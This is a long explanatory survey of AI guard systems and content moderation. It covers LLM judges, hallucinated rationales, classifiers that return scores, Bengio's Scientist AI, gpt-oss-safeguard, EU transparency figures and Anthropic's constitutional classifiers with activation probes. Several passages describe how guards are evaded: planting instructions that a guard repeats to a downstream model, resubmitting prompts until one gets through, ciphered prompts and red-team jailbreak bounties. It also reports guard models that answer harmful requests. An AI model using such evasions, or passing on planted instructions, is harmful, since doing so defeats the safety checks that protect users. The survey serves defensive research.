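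| Judge | Flags that at least one other judge confirmed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 96% |

Almost a third of GPT-6.1 Sol's flags had no support from the other four judges. The study had no expert labels, so the table can't show how many of these flags were false. Some may mark real hallucinations that the other judges missed. GPT-6.1 Sol also had the highest flag rate, and a judge that flags more will tend to have more unconfirmed flags.

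Asking a judge to quote evidence can make it less careful. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 3,010 examples of misbehaviour and matching harmless behaviour. In one version the models gave only a verdict, and in the other they also had to quote the evidence whenever they reported misbehaviour. For explicit safety violations, asking for quotations reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms. The researchers suspect that it encourages a model to read too much into any passage that sounds suspicious and is easy to quote. It helped little in detecting sycophancy and biased reasoning, where the evidence is often spread over the whole text.

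A stricter request can make a judge reject nearly everything. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) asked model judges whether an analysis of a security flaw was correct. When the judges had to quote code for every condition the flaw depended on, they accepted almost no analyses. In both studies, requiring evidence changed how readily the judges found fault but didn't clearly make them better at telling good from bad.

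Models used as judges may also invent the rules they apply. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes a test in which models wrote rulings for a Polish exam that qualifies people to decide public procurement appeals. It reports that the models rarely made up facts, but they cited statutes that don't exist and applied real ones to the wrong points. Every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions, despite having access to many earlier cases.

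### Why a false reason can do more harm than a false label

A reviewer who receives only a label has to read the exchange to decide whether the label is right. If the guard also writes a reason, the reviewer may accept it without reading the exchange. Suppose a guard raises 100 false alarms, and the reviewer clears 90% of those whose exchanges they read. With labels alone, the reviewer reads all 100 exchanges and wrongly upholds 10 alarms. If convincing reasons lead the reviewer to read only 50 exchanges and accept the guard's account of the rest, they wrongly uphold 5 of the alarms they check and all 50 of the others, for a total of 55.

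Even people with legal training can fail to notice false reasons. In July 2025 Julien Xavier Neals, a US federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion that contained fabricated quotes and a reference to a case that seems never to have existed. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) cites this as an example of the danger of confabulation. A content moderator with many cases has much less time than a judge to check each one.

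A false reason can also lead a reviewer to reject a correct verdict. If a guard rightly flags an exchange but supports the flag with an invented quotation, a careful reviewer may fail to find the quotation and dismiss a real violation. Ordinary accuracy tests can't detect this problem because they only check the verdict against the correct label. The reason may also reach people who never see the exchange, for example in a notice to a suspended user.

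A model's reasons for a decision can mislead without containing anything false. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked moderation models to support their decisions with excerpts from a social media platform's policy. Given a crude insult about Christ, one model stressed the attack on Christian beliefs and chose "intolerance", while another stressed the language and chose "rude". Two of the researchers then judged which model had the better policy support each time the models disagreed. Their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A reviewer who sees only one of two such justifications may well accept it.

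A false quotation is easier to expose than a false label, as long as someone checks it against the source. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) describes a grading system that relies on this. A language model has to support each finding with an exact quotation, and ordinary code checks that the quotation occurs in the source. The model may pass an answer but not fail one. A person reviews adverse findings and any quotations that the code can't confirm.

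This check catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that only weakly support a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims that models had backed with genuine quotations. Depending on the model, the quotations fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the claims. They partly supported most of the others and rarely contradicted a claim. A language model made these judgments, but it agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 70 cases. A guard could therefore quote a user accurately and still accuse them of more than the quotation shows.

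### Verdicts that software can't use

A guard that writes free text can also fail by giving no verdict for the system to extract. Young found that 13–21% of Nemotron-Safety-8B's outputs contained no recognisable verdict when he varied the instructions. A system can treat these outputs as "safe" and miss any harmful prompts among them, or treat them as "unsafe" and refuse any harmless ones. At a rate of 13% on ordinary traffic, treating them as "unsafe" would mean refusing about 130,000 harmless exchanges in every million.

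Some guard models also occasionally answer a harmful request instead of judging it, as Young reported in November 2025.

The wording of the instructions also affects accuracy, much more for some guards than for others. Young tested five guards with seven prompt templates. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by only 1.0 percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. A guard's own template wasn't always the best, so developers can't assume the default works well.

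A generator may also give different answers to the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Similarly, in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), model judges often disagreed with one another about whether passages from a court case supported its outcome, while a human expert's judgments were stable. The sample had only 30 documents, so this result is suggestive at best.

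Variation between runs helps an attacker, who can resubmit the same prompt. If a guard blocks a harmful prompt 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The attacker has to find a new wording if the guard always gives the same verdict on the same text.

Developers can fix some of these problems while still using a generator. They can force the model to choose between permitted words, which removes the parsing problem, and they can turn off random sampling. But *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes in its review of earlier research that a forced answer may differ from the one the model would have given freely.

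### The argument for narrow outputs

A more thorough solution is a component that can't write text. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it calls a "System One" model. Like a language model, Jev takes a written context and a question, but it returns a probability for each of the possible answers, which the developer supplies with each request. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a similar model and gives three reasons for using one: text is slow to generate, other software has to parse it, and it doesn't directly contain a probability for each option. GLiDE learns from a reasoning model and is meant to match its accuracy in a single pass.

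For a safety system, the main attraction of a score is that it gives later components very little information. Suppose instead that a reasoning guard sends a report to a second language model, which decides what to do. An attacker could plant an instruction in the original prompt and hope that the guard repeats it in the report, where the second model might follow it. A score can't carry such an instruction. According to Tang and Zheng, Jev's probabilities are always one of the hundred values from 0.01 to 1.00, so each carries less than seven bits of information. An attacker may still trick the guard into returning the wrong number, but can't pass anything else to later components.

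Narrow outputs also make a system easier to inspect. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a medical system in which a model scores fixed options and a separate program applies fixed rules to the scores. The researchers published every question and every possible answer, so anyone can work out in advance what the program will do for any set of scores, though not whether the scores will be right.

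Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within days of Jev's release and found that returning a verdict without text did not in itself improve accuracy. The clearest gains were in speed and cost. These models also weren't perfectly stable. In one study, repeating identical requests changed 4 of 510 Jev labels. Renaming the yes/no options could also reverse decisions, in 76.9% of cases for one open model and 19.5% for another.

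Scores can also mislead. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) asked three such models which of ten passages helped show whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older. The answer requires a passage about each player, but all three models gave Rubin's passage more than 0.90 and Sharapova's less than 0.10. The probabilities must add up to 1, so two correct options can't both score highly. A guard that chooses from a list of rules could fail in the same way when a message breaks two of them. Asking a separate yes/no question for each rule avoids this problem, but the same study found that Jev's yes/no scores fit poorly with a threshold of 0.5, even though they ranked items well. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) also found that Jev's confidence was not consistently calibrated.

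### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues take the case for narrow outputs further. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. One use would be to guard other AI systems, including powerful agents. They worry that a guard with goals might slant its answers toward an outcome it prefers, so they want one that only predicts.

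Before an agent acts, the guard would go through three steps:

1. It generates plausible interpretations of the safety rules.
2. It estimates the probability that the action violates at least one of them.
3. It rejects the action if the probability is above a threshold.

Suppose the rule is "do not damage users' data" and an agent tries to delete old log files. The guard assigns weights of 50%, 40% and 10% to three interpretations of the rule. Under these interpretations, the probability that the deletion breaks the rule is 1%, 2% and 60%. The weighted average is 7.3%, so a guard that blocks actions above 10% would allow the deletion. But if the guard treats the third interpretation as plausible, its 60% is enough to block the deletion. This approach handles vague rules cautiously but causes more false alarms.

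Several design choices are supposed to keep the predictor free of goals. Training never rewards it for how its answers affect the world. It keeps no memory between queries, so identical queries get identical answers. Its training data separates "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that it learns to treat human writing as evidence to explain rather than text to imitate.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that still uses generated text but checks each statement. An Explainer proposes relevant statements, and a Predictor gives each one a probability. A fabricated statement should receive a low probability and so have little influence on the result. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the odds of harm if it releases the answer with the odds if it stays silent. If harm has a 1% chance either way, releasing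 the answer adds no risk. If releasing it raises the chance to 5%, the odds rise about fivefold, and the system withholds the answer if that increase exceeds its limit.

The paper also gives a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, and C is the most that training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that C is small because training does not reward such coordination.

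The argument addresses hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, says the argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse and depends on assumptions that still need testing. The paper also leaves prompt injection out of scope, and it specifies what the program that prepares the training data must do but doesn't provide that program. Honest mistakes and manipulated inputs cause most of the guard failures researchers have measured, so a Scientist AI could satisfy the theorem and still be a poor guard.

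### What a bare score leaves out

A person who receives a score of 0.93 can't argue that a quotation is out of context or that the rule has an exception, because the score doesn't identify the quotation or the rule. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values, all of which involve reasons. Reviewers may also need reasons. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends written reasons for hard cases, and suggests using models to point moderators to the relevant clauses of a long policy.

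Bengio and his colleagues partly accept this objection. Their system could return the statements that led to its estimate, and a user could ask for more detail about any of them. But they concede in their 2025 proposal that the more precise answer will often remain impossible to interpret, like an expert's intuition.

Other researchers try to recover a model's reasons after it has made a decision. *Jevidence* (2026) does this for a model that writes no text, by looking for the parts of a document that support its decision. The passages come from the document, so the quotations are not invented, but they may not be convincing. In the study of court cases, legal experts disagreed with the passages that such methods extracted for a classifier's predictions.

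A system could also have a classifier make the decision and a generator write the explanation, with code to check the quotations in the explanation. The explanation would give a user something to contest, but it might not describe why the classifier gave its score. A reasoning guard's explanation can have the same problem if the guard produces a verdict first and then justifies it.

Narrowing a generator's outputs also doesn't help when the underlying model fails to recognise harm. If a developer builds a classifier and a reasoning guard from the same base model, both may miss the same unfamiliar slang or disguised request. A model like GLiDE, which learns from another model's answers, is likely to learn some of that model's mistakes. Tang and Zheng report that when a decision model passes uncertain cases to a stronger judge, the judge may repeat the decision model's confident errors.

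Overlap between two guards' misses can cancel most of the benefit of the second guard. If each guard misses 10% of harmful items independently, 1% get past both, but if the second guard also misses 70% of the items the first one misses, 7% get past both. An operator can measure this overlap by running both guards on the same labelled harmful items and counting those that both miss. Guards with different base models and training data will probably share fewer misses, but may still share some because many developers train on the same public datasets.

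## Evidence from content moderation

Social media companies have used machine-learning classifiers to moderate posts since around 2016 (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). Some now give part of this work to language models that read the written rules. EU law requires the largest platforms to publish error figures for their automated systems, so moderation offers evidence about guards from far more examples than any benchmark contains.

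### Learning a rule or reading it

OpenAI notes that a conventional classifier has to infer a platform's rule from labelled posts, without being given the policy itself. If a rule bans selling prescription drugs but allows discussion of side effects, and few labelled posts mention side effects, the classifier may just learn to detect drug names.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, reads the written policy each time it classifies content. It can classify a single message or a whole chat, and it returns its reasoning and a decision. The policy needn't concern safety. OpenAI suggests that a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, or a review site could use it to find reviews that look fake.

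The model comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. It follows an approach that OpenAI developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner on policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts. Labels therefore still matter in training, but the model learns from them how to apply policies in general instead of one particular policy.

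OpenAI did not train gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning directly. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model is supposed to interpret. The reasoning may therefore mislead a developer who reads it to find out why a policy isn't working.

### How well gpt-oss-safeguard did

OpenAI ran three tests. In the hardest, each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the expert labels for all of them. Another test used a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, with the company's internal policies as instructions. The third used ToxicChat, with a short handwritten prompt.

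| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

An accuracy of 46% is better than it sounds, because a model has to judge every policy correctly for its answer to count. If there were five policies, a model that judged each one correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

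The extra training raised the larger model's score by almost 14 points on this test. The gain was under three points on the two public datasets, where the smaller version did as well as the larger one.

None of these tests includes a classifier trained on labels, so they don't show how much better a classifier with enough good labels can do, which is the first limit OpenAI states. Ovalle and colleagues partly fill this gap with a comparison in which a classifier had much better recall than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at a 5% false positive rate. The classifier judged conversations without being given a policy, while most of the models it was compared with, including DeepSeek and both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, received the full 14-category policy. This comparison is close to a best case for the classifier, because its developers built it around the same policy.

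The second limit is that gpt-oss-safeguard, according to OpenAI, takes too much time and compute to run easily on all of a platform's content. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. The company saves some compute by placing fast classifiers in front of Safety Reasoner, and in some cases it lets the user's session continue while the check is still running.

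### When retraining pays off

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) and *CoPE* (2025) both point out that the main drawback of learning from labels is having to retrain for every new policy. How long a rule will last therefore matters.

Suppose a platform changes a rule and needs 30 days to relabel posts and retrain its classifier. Until then, the old classifier gets 12% of the relevant posts wrong. The new one gets 4% wrong, and a reasoning guard that reads the new policy gets 6% wrong from the first day. The classifier route makes fewer errors overall only if the rule lasts longer than

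30 × (12 − 4) / (6 − 4) = 120 days

If the platform expects to revise the rule again within four months, it is better off with the reasoning guard, even though the retrained classifier is more accurate.

The platform could also use the reasoning guard during those 30 days and then switch. The gain of two percentage points would then have to justify the labelling. At 30 seconds each, 20,000 labels take about 167 hours. A forum with 100 relevant posts a day would avoid about 670 mistakes over the rest of the year, so it would spend 15 minutes on labelling per mistake avoided. With 100,000 posts a day, it would spend less than a second. Each post also adds to the reasoning guard's compute bill but not to the cost of labelling. Training a classifier is therefore usually the better choice for large platforms with stable rules, but usually not for small platforms or those facing a new kind of harm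 with few examples to label.

Editing a policy also takes work, because a language model's decisions are sensitive to wording and a developer still needs a labelled test set to check each edit. *Case as Judge* proposes a compromise in which the system stores past decisions as precedents. For each new post, the system counts the current label of every sufficiently similar precedent as a vote. When the policy changes, the platform relabels the precedents without changing the models.

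Guards may also fail to follow a new policy, as *PolicyShiftGuard* found for images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested image guards under five increasingly strict policies and found that reinforcement learning reduced this problem but did not solve it.

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) collected the first such reports, for the second half of 2025, in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. The table shows five of the eight platforms. Its last column is calculated from the other three columns.

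| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | 145% (impossible) |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |

If a platform measured accuracy A, precision P and recall R on the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules is

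π = (1 − A) / (1 − R + R(1 − P)/P)

The platforms appear to have measured very different things. TikTok's figures are possible only if nearly everything in its sample broke the rules, perhaps because it tested posts that had already been flagged. YouTube's figures fit a sample in which about 1% of items broke the rules. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items, though averaging across countries might explain them.

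Facebook's system missed almost half of the violating content, but violations were so rare that its accuracy still rounded to 100%. A system that never flagged anything would have the same accuracy as YouTube's. YouTube also reported a recall of 99.96% for ads, so its tiny recall for other content may be due more to an unusual way of counting than to a broken classifier.

### Why appeals mislead in both directions

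Many platforms also report how often they reverse their decisions. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU in the first half of 2025. Meta removed 23.8 million pieces of non-advertising content from Facebook, 81% of them automatically. It received about 2.25 million complaints about such removals and restored the content in 786,000 cases. That is 35% of the complaints and roughly 3.3% of the removals, which is approximate because some complaints concerned earlier removals.

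People are more likely to appeal a removal they consider unfair, so the percentage of appealed removals that Meta reverses overstates how often it is wrong. The percentage of all removals reversed on appeal leaves out many mistakes because many people never appeal.

Relabelling a random sample of removals avoids both problems. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted on and has people judge each item again, sometimes with a third person to settle disagreements. In January 2025, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026.

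If one in ten of the 23.8 million removals in the EU was wrong, Meta made about 2.4 million mistakes there in six months, three times as many as it corrected after complaints. The comparison is rough because the precision figures are global, come from a later period and include decisions by human reviewers. They also exclude violations that Meta missed.

Stable precision can hide a growing number of mistakes. Meta's *False Positive Volume* points out that wrongful removals increase whenever the company removes more content at the same precision. A bug also more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

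Reversals vary greatly by category. The table uses Meta's figures for Facebook in the first half of 2025.

| Reason for removal | Share removed automatically | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 94% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 55% |
| Spam | 99% | 27% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 16% |
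| Hateful conduct | 49% | 12% |

The three categories with the most automation have the highest reversal rates. Automation may make more mistakes that are easy to correct on review. But the categories also differ in other ways, and reviewers may find it easier to agree about nudity than about hate.

Meta also reports that it later reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram. This figure covers actions on both content and accounts, including the 105 million Facebook accounts that automated systems closed in those six months. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate was at least 5.9% in every official EU language. Meta cautions that some restored items did break the rules and that it never restores some items it wrongly removed.

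Other sources show that the reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8% of those removed. Across the platforms that disclosed outcomes, Maynard finds that 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints succeeded. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives a rate of 30% for 165 million complaints since the law took effect.

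Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard reports that 85.5% of the 7,770 decisions by such bodies went against the platform, and leaves open whether strong cases or lenient internal reviews explain this. Default decisions likely explain the high rate. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the centre found for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. Including these, the platforms lost 88% of the time. Where the centre could examine the content, it overturned 52% of removals and 63% of decisions to leave content up, though these cases came only from people determined enough to pursue a dispute that far.

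### The move to language models

In January 2025 Meta said it had begun to use language models for a second opinion on some content. By that autumn it had tested newer models that detected accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers, and it planned to move much of its enforcement to such models over the next few years. According to Bernard, TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI. TikTok's EU report lists about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated, according to Social Media Today. That percentage doesn't show how often the automation is wrong or how much of it uses language models.

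The best sign of a benefit so far comes from Meta. The prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. However, Meta had announced in March that AI tools would also help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. Changes in measurement have moved these numbers before, as in 2025, when nudity on Instagram appeared to rise because Meta had retrained its reviewers. Some of the fall on Facebook could also come from the new way of measuring.

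Language models that read a policy have little in common with the systems that platforms relied on in 2020, when the pandemic kept many human moderators at home and automated removal expanded. Error rates from that period are therefore weak evidence of how well these models perform.

### Errors across languages and dialects

Meta's automated removals on Facebook are much less reliable in some languages than in others, at least as measured by reversals. In the first half of 2025, Meta reversed 24.7% of automated actions on Maltese content, 23.1% on Italian and 20.6% on Spanish, compared with 10.7% on English and 5.9% on Slovenian. Small languages did not always do worst, since Estonian and Irish also had rates below 7%. A low rate could mean that the classifier makes few mistakes or that users rarely complain.

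The reports for the second half of the year were less useful for comparing languages than they should have been. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, and TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country.

There is less evidence from outside the EU. The digital rights group EFF writes that, according to documents the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked from Meta, algorithms for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. This probably means that 77% of deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts.

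Classifiers also misjudge how particular groups talk. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes an audit of AutoMod, Twitch's filter for live chat. The researchers sent it more than 107,000 comments from four datasets. AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages on some datasets, but removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or to empower. Such a filter will block people who reclaim a slur for their own group far more often than people who insult that group without using slurs.

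*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research in which harm detectors disproportionately flagged text that resembled African American English, even when it didn't mention race. Grammar and word choice alone could change whether a detector flagged the text. When a classifier is trained on human labels, a likely cause is that annotators mistook the dialect for hostility.

A guard that reads a written policy avoids that problem but has others from pretraining. The same review cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten language models and found that nine associated speakers of the dialect with more negative adjectives when describing a neighbour, and all ten did when describing a roommate. The models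 were not making moderation decisions, so it is still unclear how often these associations change a guard's verdict.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard's multilingual performance only in chat. At its highest reasoning effort, the larger model scored 85.3% on exam questions translated into Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. It will probably misapply policies more often to Yoruba text than to Spanish text because it understands Yoruba much less well, but the exam scores don't measure how much more often.

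A written policy has the practical advantage that a developer can add a sentence permitting reclaimed slurs, with a few examples, and test the change the same day. The fix works only if the model can interpret the dialect well enough to recognise when a slur is reclaimed.

### What carries over to AI systems

Base rates from content moderation carry over fairly well to chatbots. OpenAI forecast that about 0.07% of conversation turns would break its policy on sexual content, which is close to the latest prevalence of nudity on Facebook. The match is partly luck, since Meta measures what remains after it has removed most violations. Still, harmful items are rare in both settings, so accuracy overstates how well classifiers work for chatbots, as it does for platforms. Requests for help with biological weapons are presumably far rarer than sexual content in either setting.

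Adversaries are a bigger problem for AI systems than for content moderation. Scammers and spammers work hard to evade moderation, but their posts have to make sense to a human audience, which limits how far they can disguise them. A prompt only has to make sense to a model, so an attacker can use ciphers or code words that no ordinary reader would follow. The attacker also finds out at once whether a prompt worked and can try another in private.

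Platforms usually have more time to act than AI safety systems do. They can remove a post an hour after it appears and still prevent most of its views, and they can restore it if they were wrong. Meta's median time to decide a complaint was 0.9 hours. By then, a chatbot's user would have received the answer long ago, and an agent may have finished its task.

The largest difference between moderating a platform and guarding a chatbot is in appeals. On a platform, an author can object when a post is removed, and a bystander who reported a harmful post can object when it stays up. In the first half of 2025, people who had reported ordinary Facebook content complained 1.9 million times about Meta's decisions, and Meta removed 190,000 more items that its own systems and reviewers had failed to act on. A private exchange with a chatbot has no bystander, and someone who gets a harmful answer they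 wanted won't report it. Users whom a guard wrongly refuses often just rephrase the question or give up. The operator of an AI system therefore has to find both kinds of error by relabelling random samples of the exchanges the guard let pass and the ones it flagged.

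## Refusal gates

A developer can put the decision to refuse in the generator or in a separate classifier. In the first case, the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, and the refusal is text that the model writes like any other. In the second, the classifier scores the exchange and can stop the answer, whatever the model has written. Large developers usually use both.

A prompt that gets a model to ignore its refusal training also gets the answer, because the same model screens the request and writes the answer. If a separate classifier scores the exchange, the attacker also has to keep that score below the blocking threshold. But the classifier can only stop an answer or let it through, whereas a trained model can leave out the dangerous details and answer the rest.

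### Judging the answer together with its prompt

Anthropic trains its gate classifiers on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as an example of what the rules permit. The first generation of these classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

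That generation had one classifier for the prompt and another that scored the answer without the prompt, so code words could fool the second one. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single "exchange classifier", which scores the prompt, then the whole exchange after each new batch of tokens. This needed no special training, because their existing prompt classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

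Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tested each system for bounties of up to $35,000. They looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query but needed 50% more compute.

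A gate that scores an answer during generation may stop it only after the user has received part of it. In tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

### A probe that scores every token

To save compute, the researchers added an activation probe, which reuses numbers the guarded model has already computed. At each token t, it combines the activations ψₜ from all of the model's layers into a logit, or log-odds of harm:

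zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

W is a list of learned weights and b is a constant.

A single odd token can have a very high logit, so during training the researchers average the logits over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token has a logit of 10 and the other 15 have logits of −3. The outlier alone would give a probability of harm above 99.99%, but the average over all 16 tokens is −2.2, which gives about 10%. In deployment, the probe uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

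The training labels cause another problem. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful answer may start with several harmless paragraphs. If two training answers share the same opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probe's prediction for that opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each token by the probe's own score:

L = Σ wₜ × lossₜ, where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

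Here lossₜ is the cross-entropy at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s, so the weights add up to 1. Most of the weight goes to the tokens where the probe's predicted probability of harm is highest.

Suppose the probe scores an exchange at three points, and the averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3. The third point gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.06, compared with 2.70 if all three points counted equally, so training puts little pressure on the probe to call the harmless opening harmful. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.04, compared with 1.03 under equal weights. The weighting therefore roughly triples the loss for a confident false alarm, which suits a gate where a single flag ends the answer.

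The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges and set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe, slightly more than got past a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers, or when they left out either the averaging or the weighted loss. They estimate that such a probe needs roughly 20,000 times less computation per token than a small language model with 4 billion parameters.

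However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. If it ran alone, a large share of its false alarms would probably be on requests from students and researchers.

### Combining the probe with an external classifier

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an external classifier, also based on Haiku 4.5. The gate then combines the two logits:

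z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose a student asks a harmless question about toxins, and the probe's logit is 2, an 88% probability of harm, while the classifier's is −4. The combined logit is −0.7, or 33%. If the probe's logit for a disguised attack is 5 and the classifier's is −1, the combined logit is 2.3, or 91%. If the gate's threshold lies between these two results, it allows the question and refuses the attack, so each component corrects the other's mistake.

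Averaging helps more when the components make different mistakes. If the errors in two scores have the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, the error in their average has a standard deviation of

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

With a correlation of 0.9, averaging reduces the typical error by only 2.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, it reduces it by 13%.

Cunningham and colleagues found that on jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two external classifiers. They think this suggests that the probe makes more independent errors. The evidence is indirect, because the scores of two accurate classifiers would also correlate. But adding the probe to the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than adding a second external classifier did, and used much less compute. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison using the test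 attacks themselves, which tends to make results look better than they are, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe.

All of these classifiers had similar training data, so the difference probably comes from the probe's input, which is the guarded model's internal state instead of the text. Anthropic also argues that this state is harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output.

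### How the four systems compare

The table shows the four systems in the order in which Cunningham and colleagues developed them. Compute is relative to the first system's.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
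| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final gate adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers. Out of a million exchanges, the probe escalates about 55,000 and the gate refuses about 500, so the gate allows about 99% of escalated exchanges.

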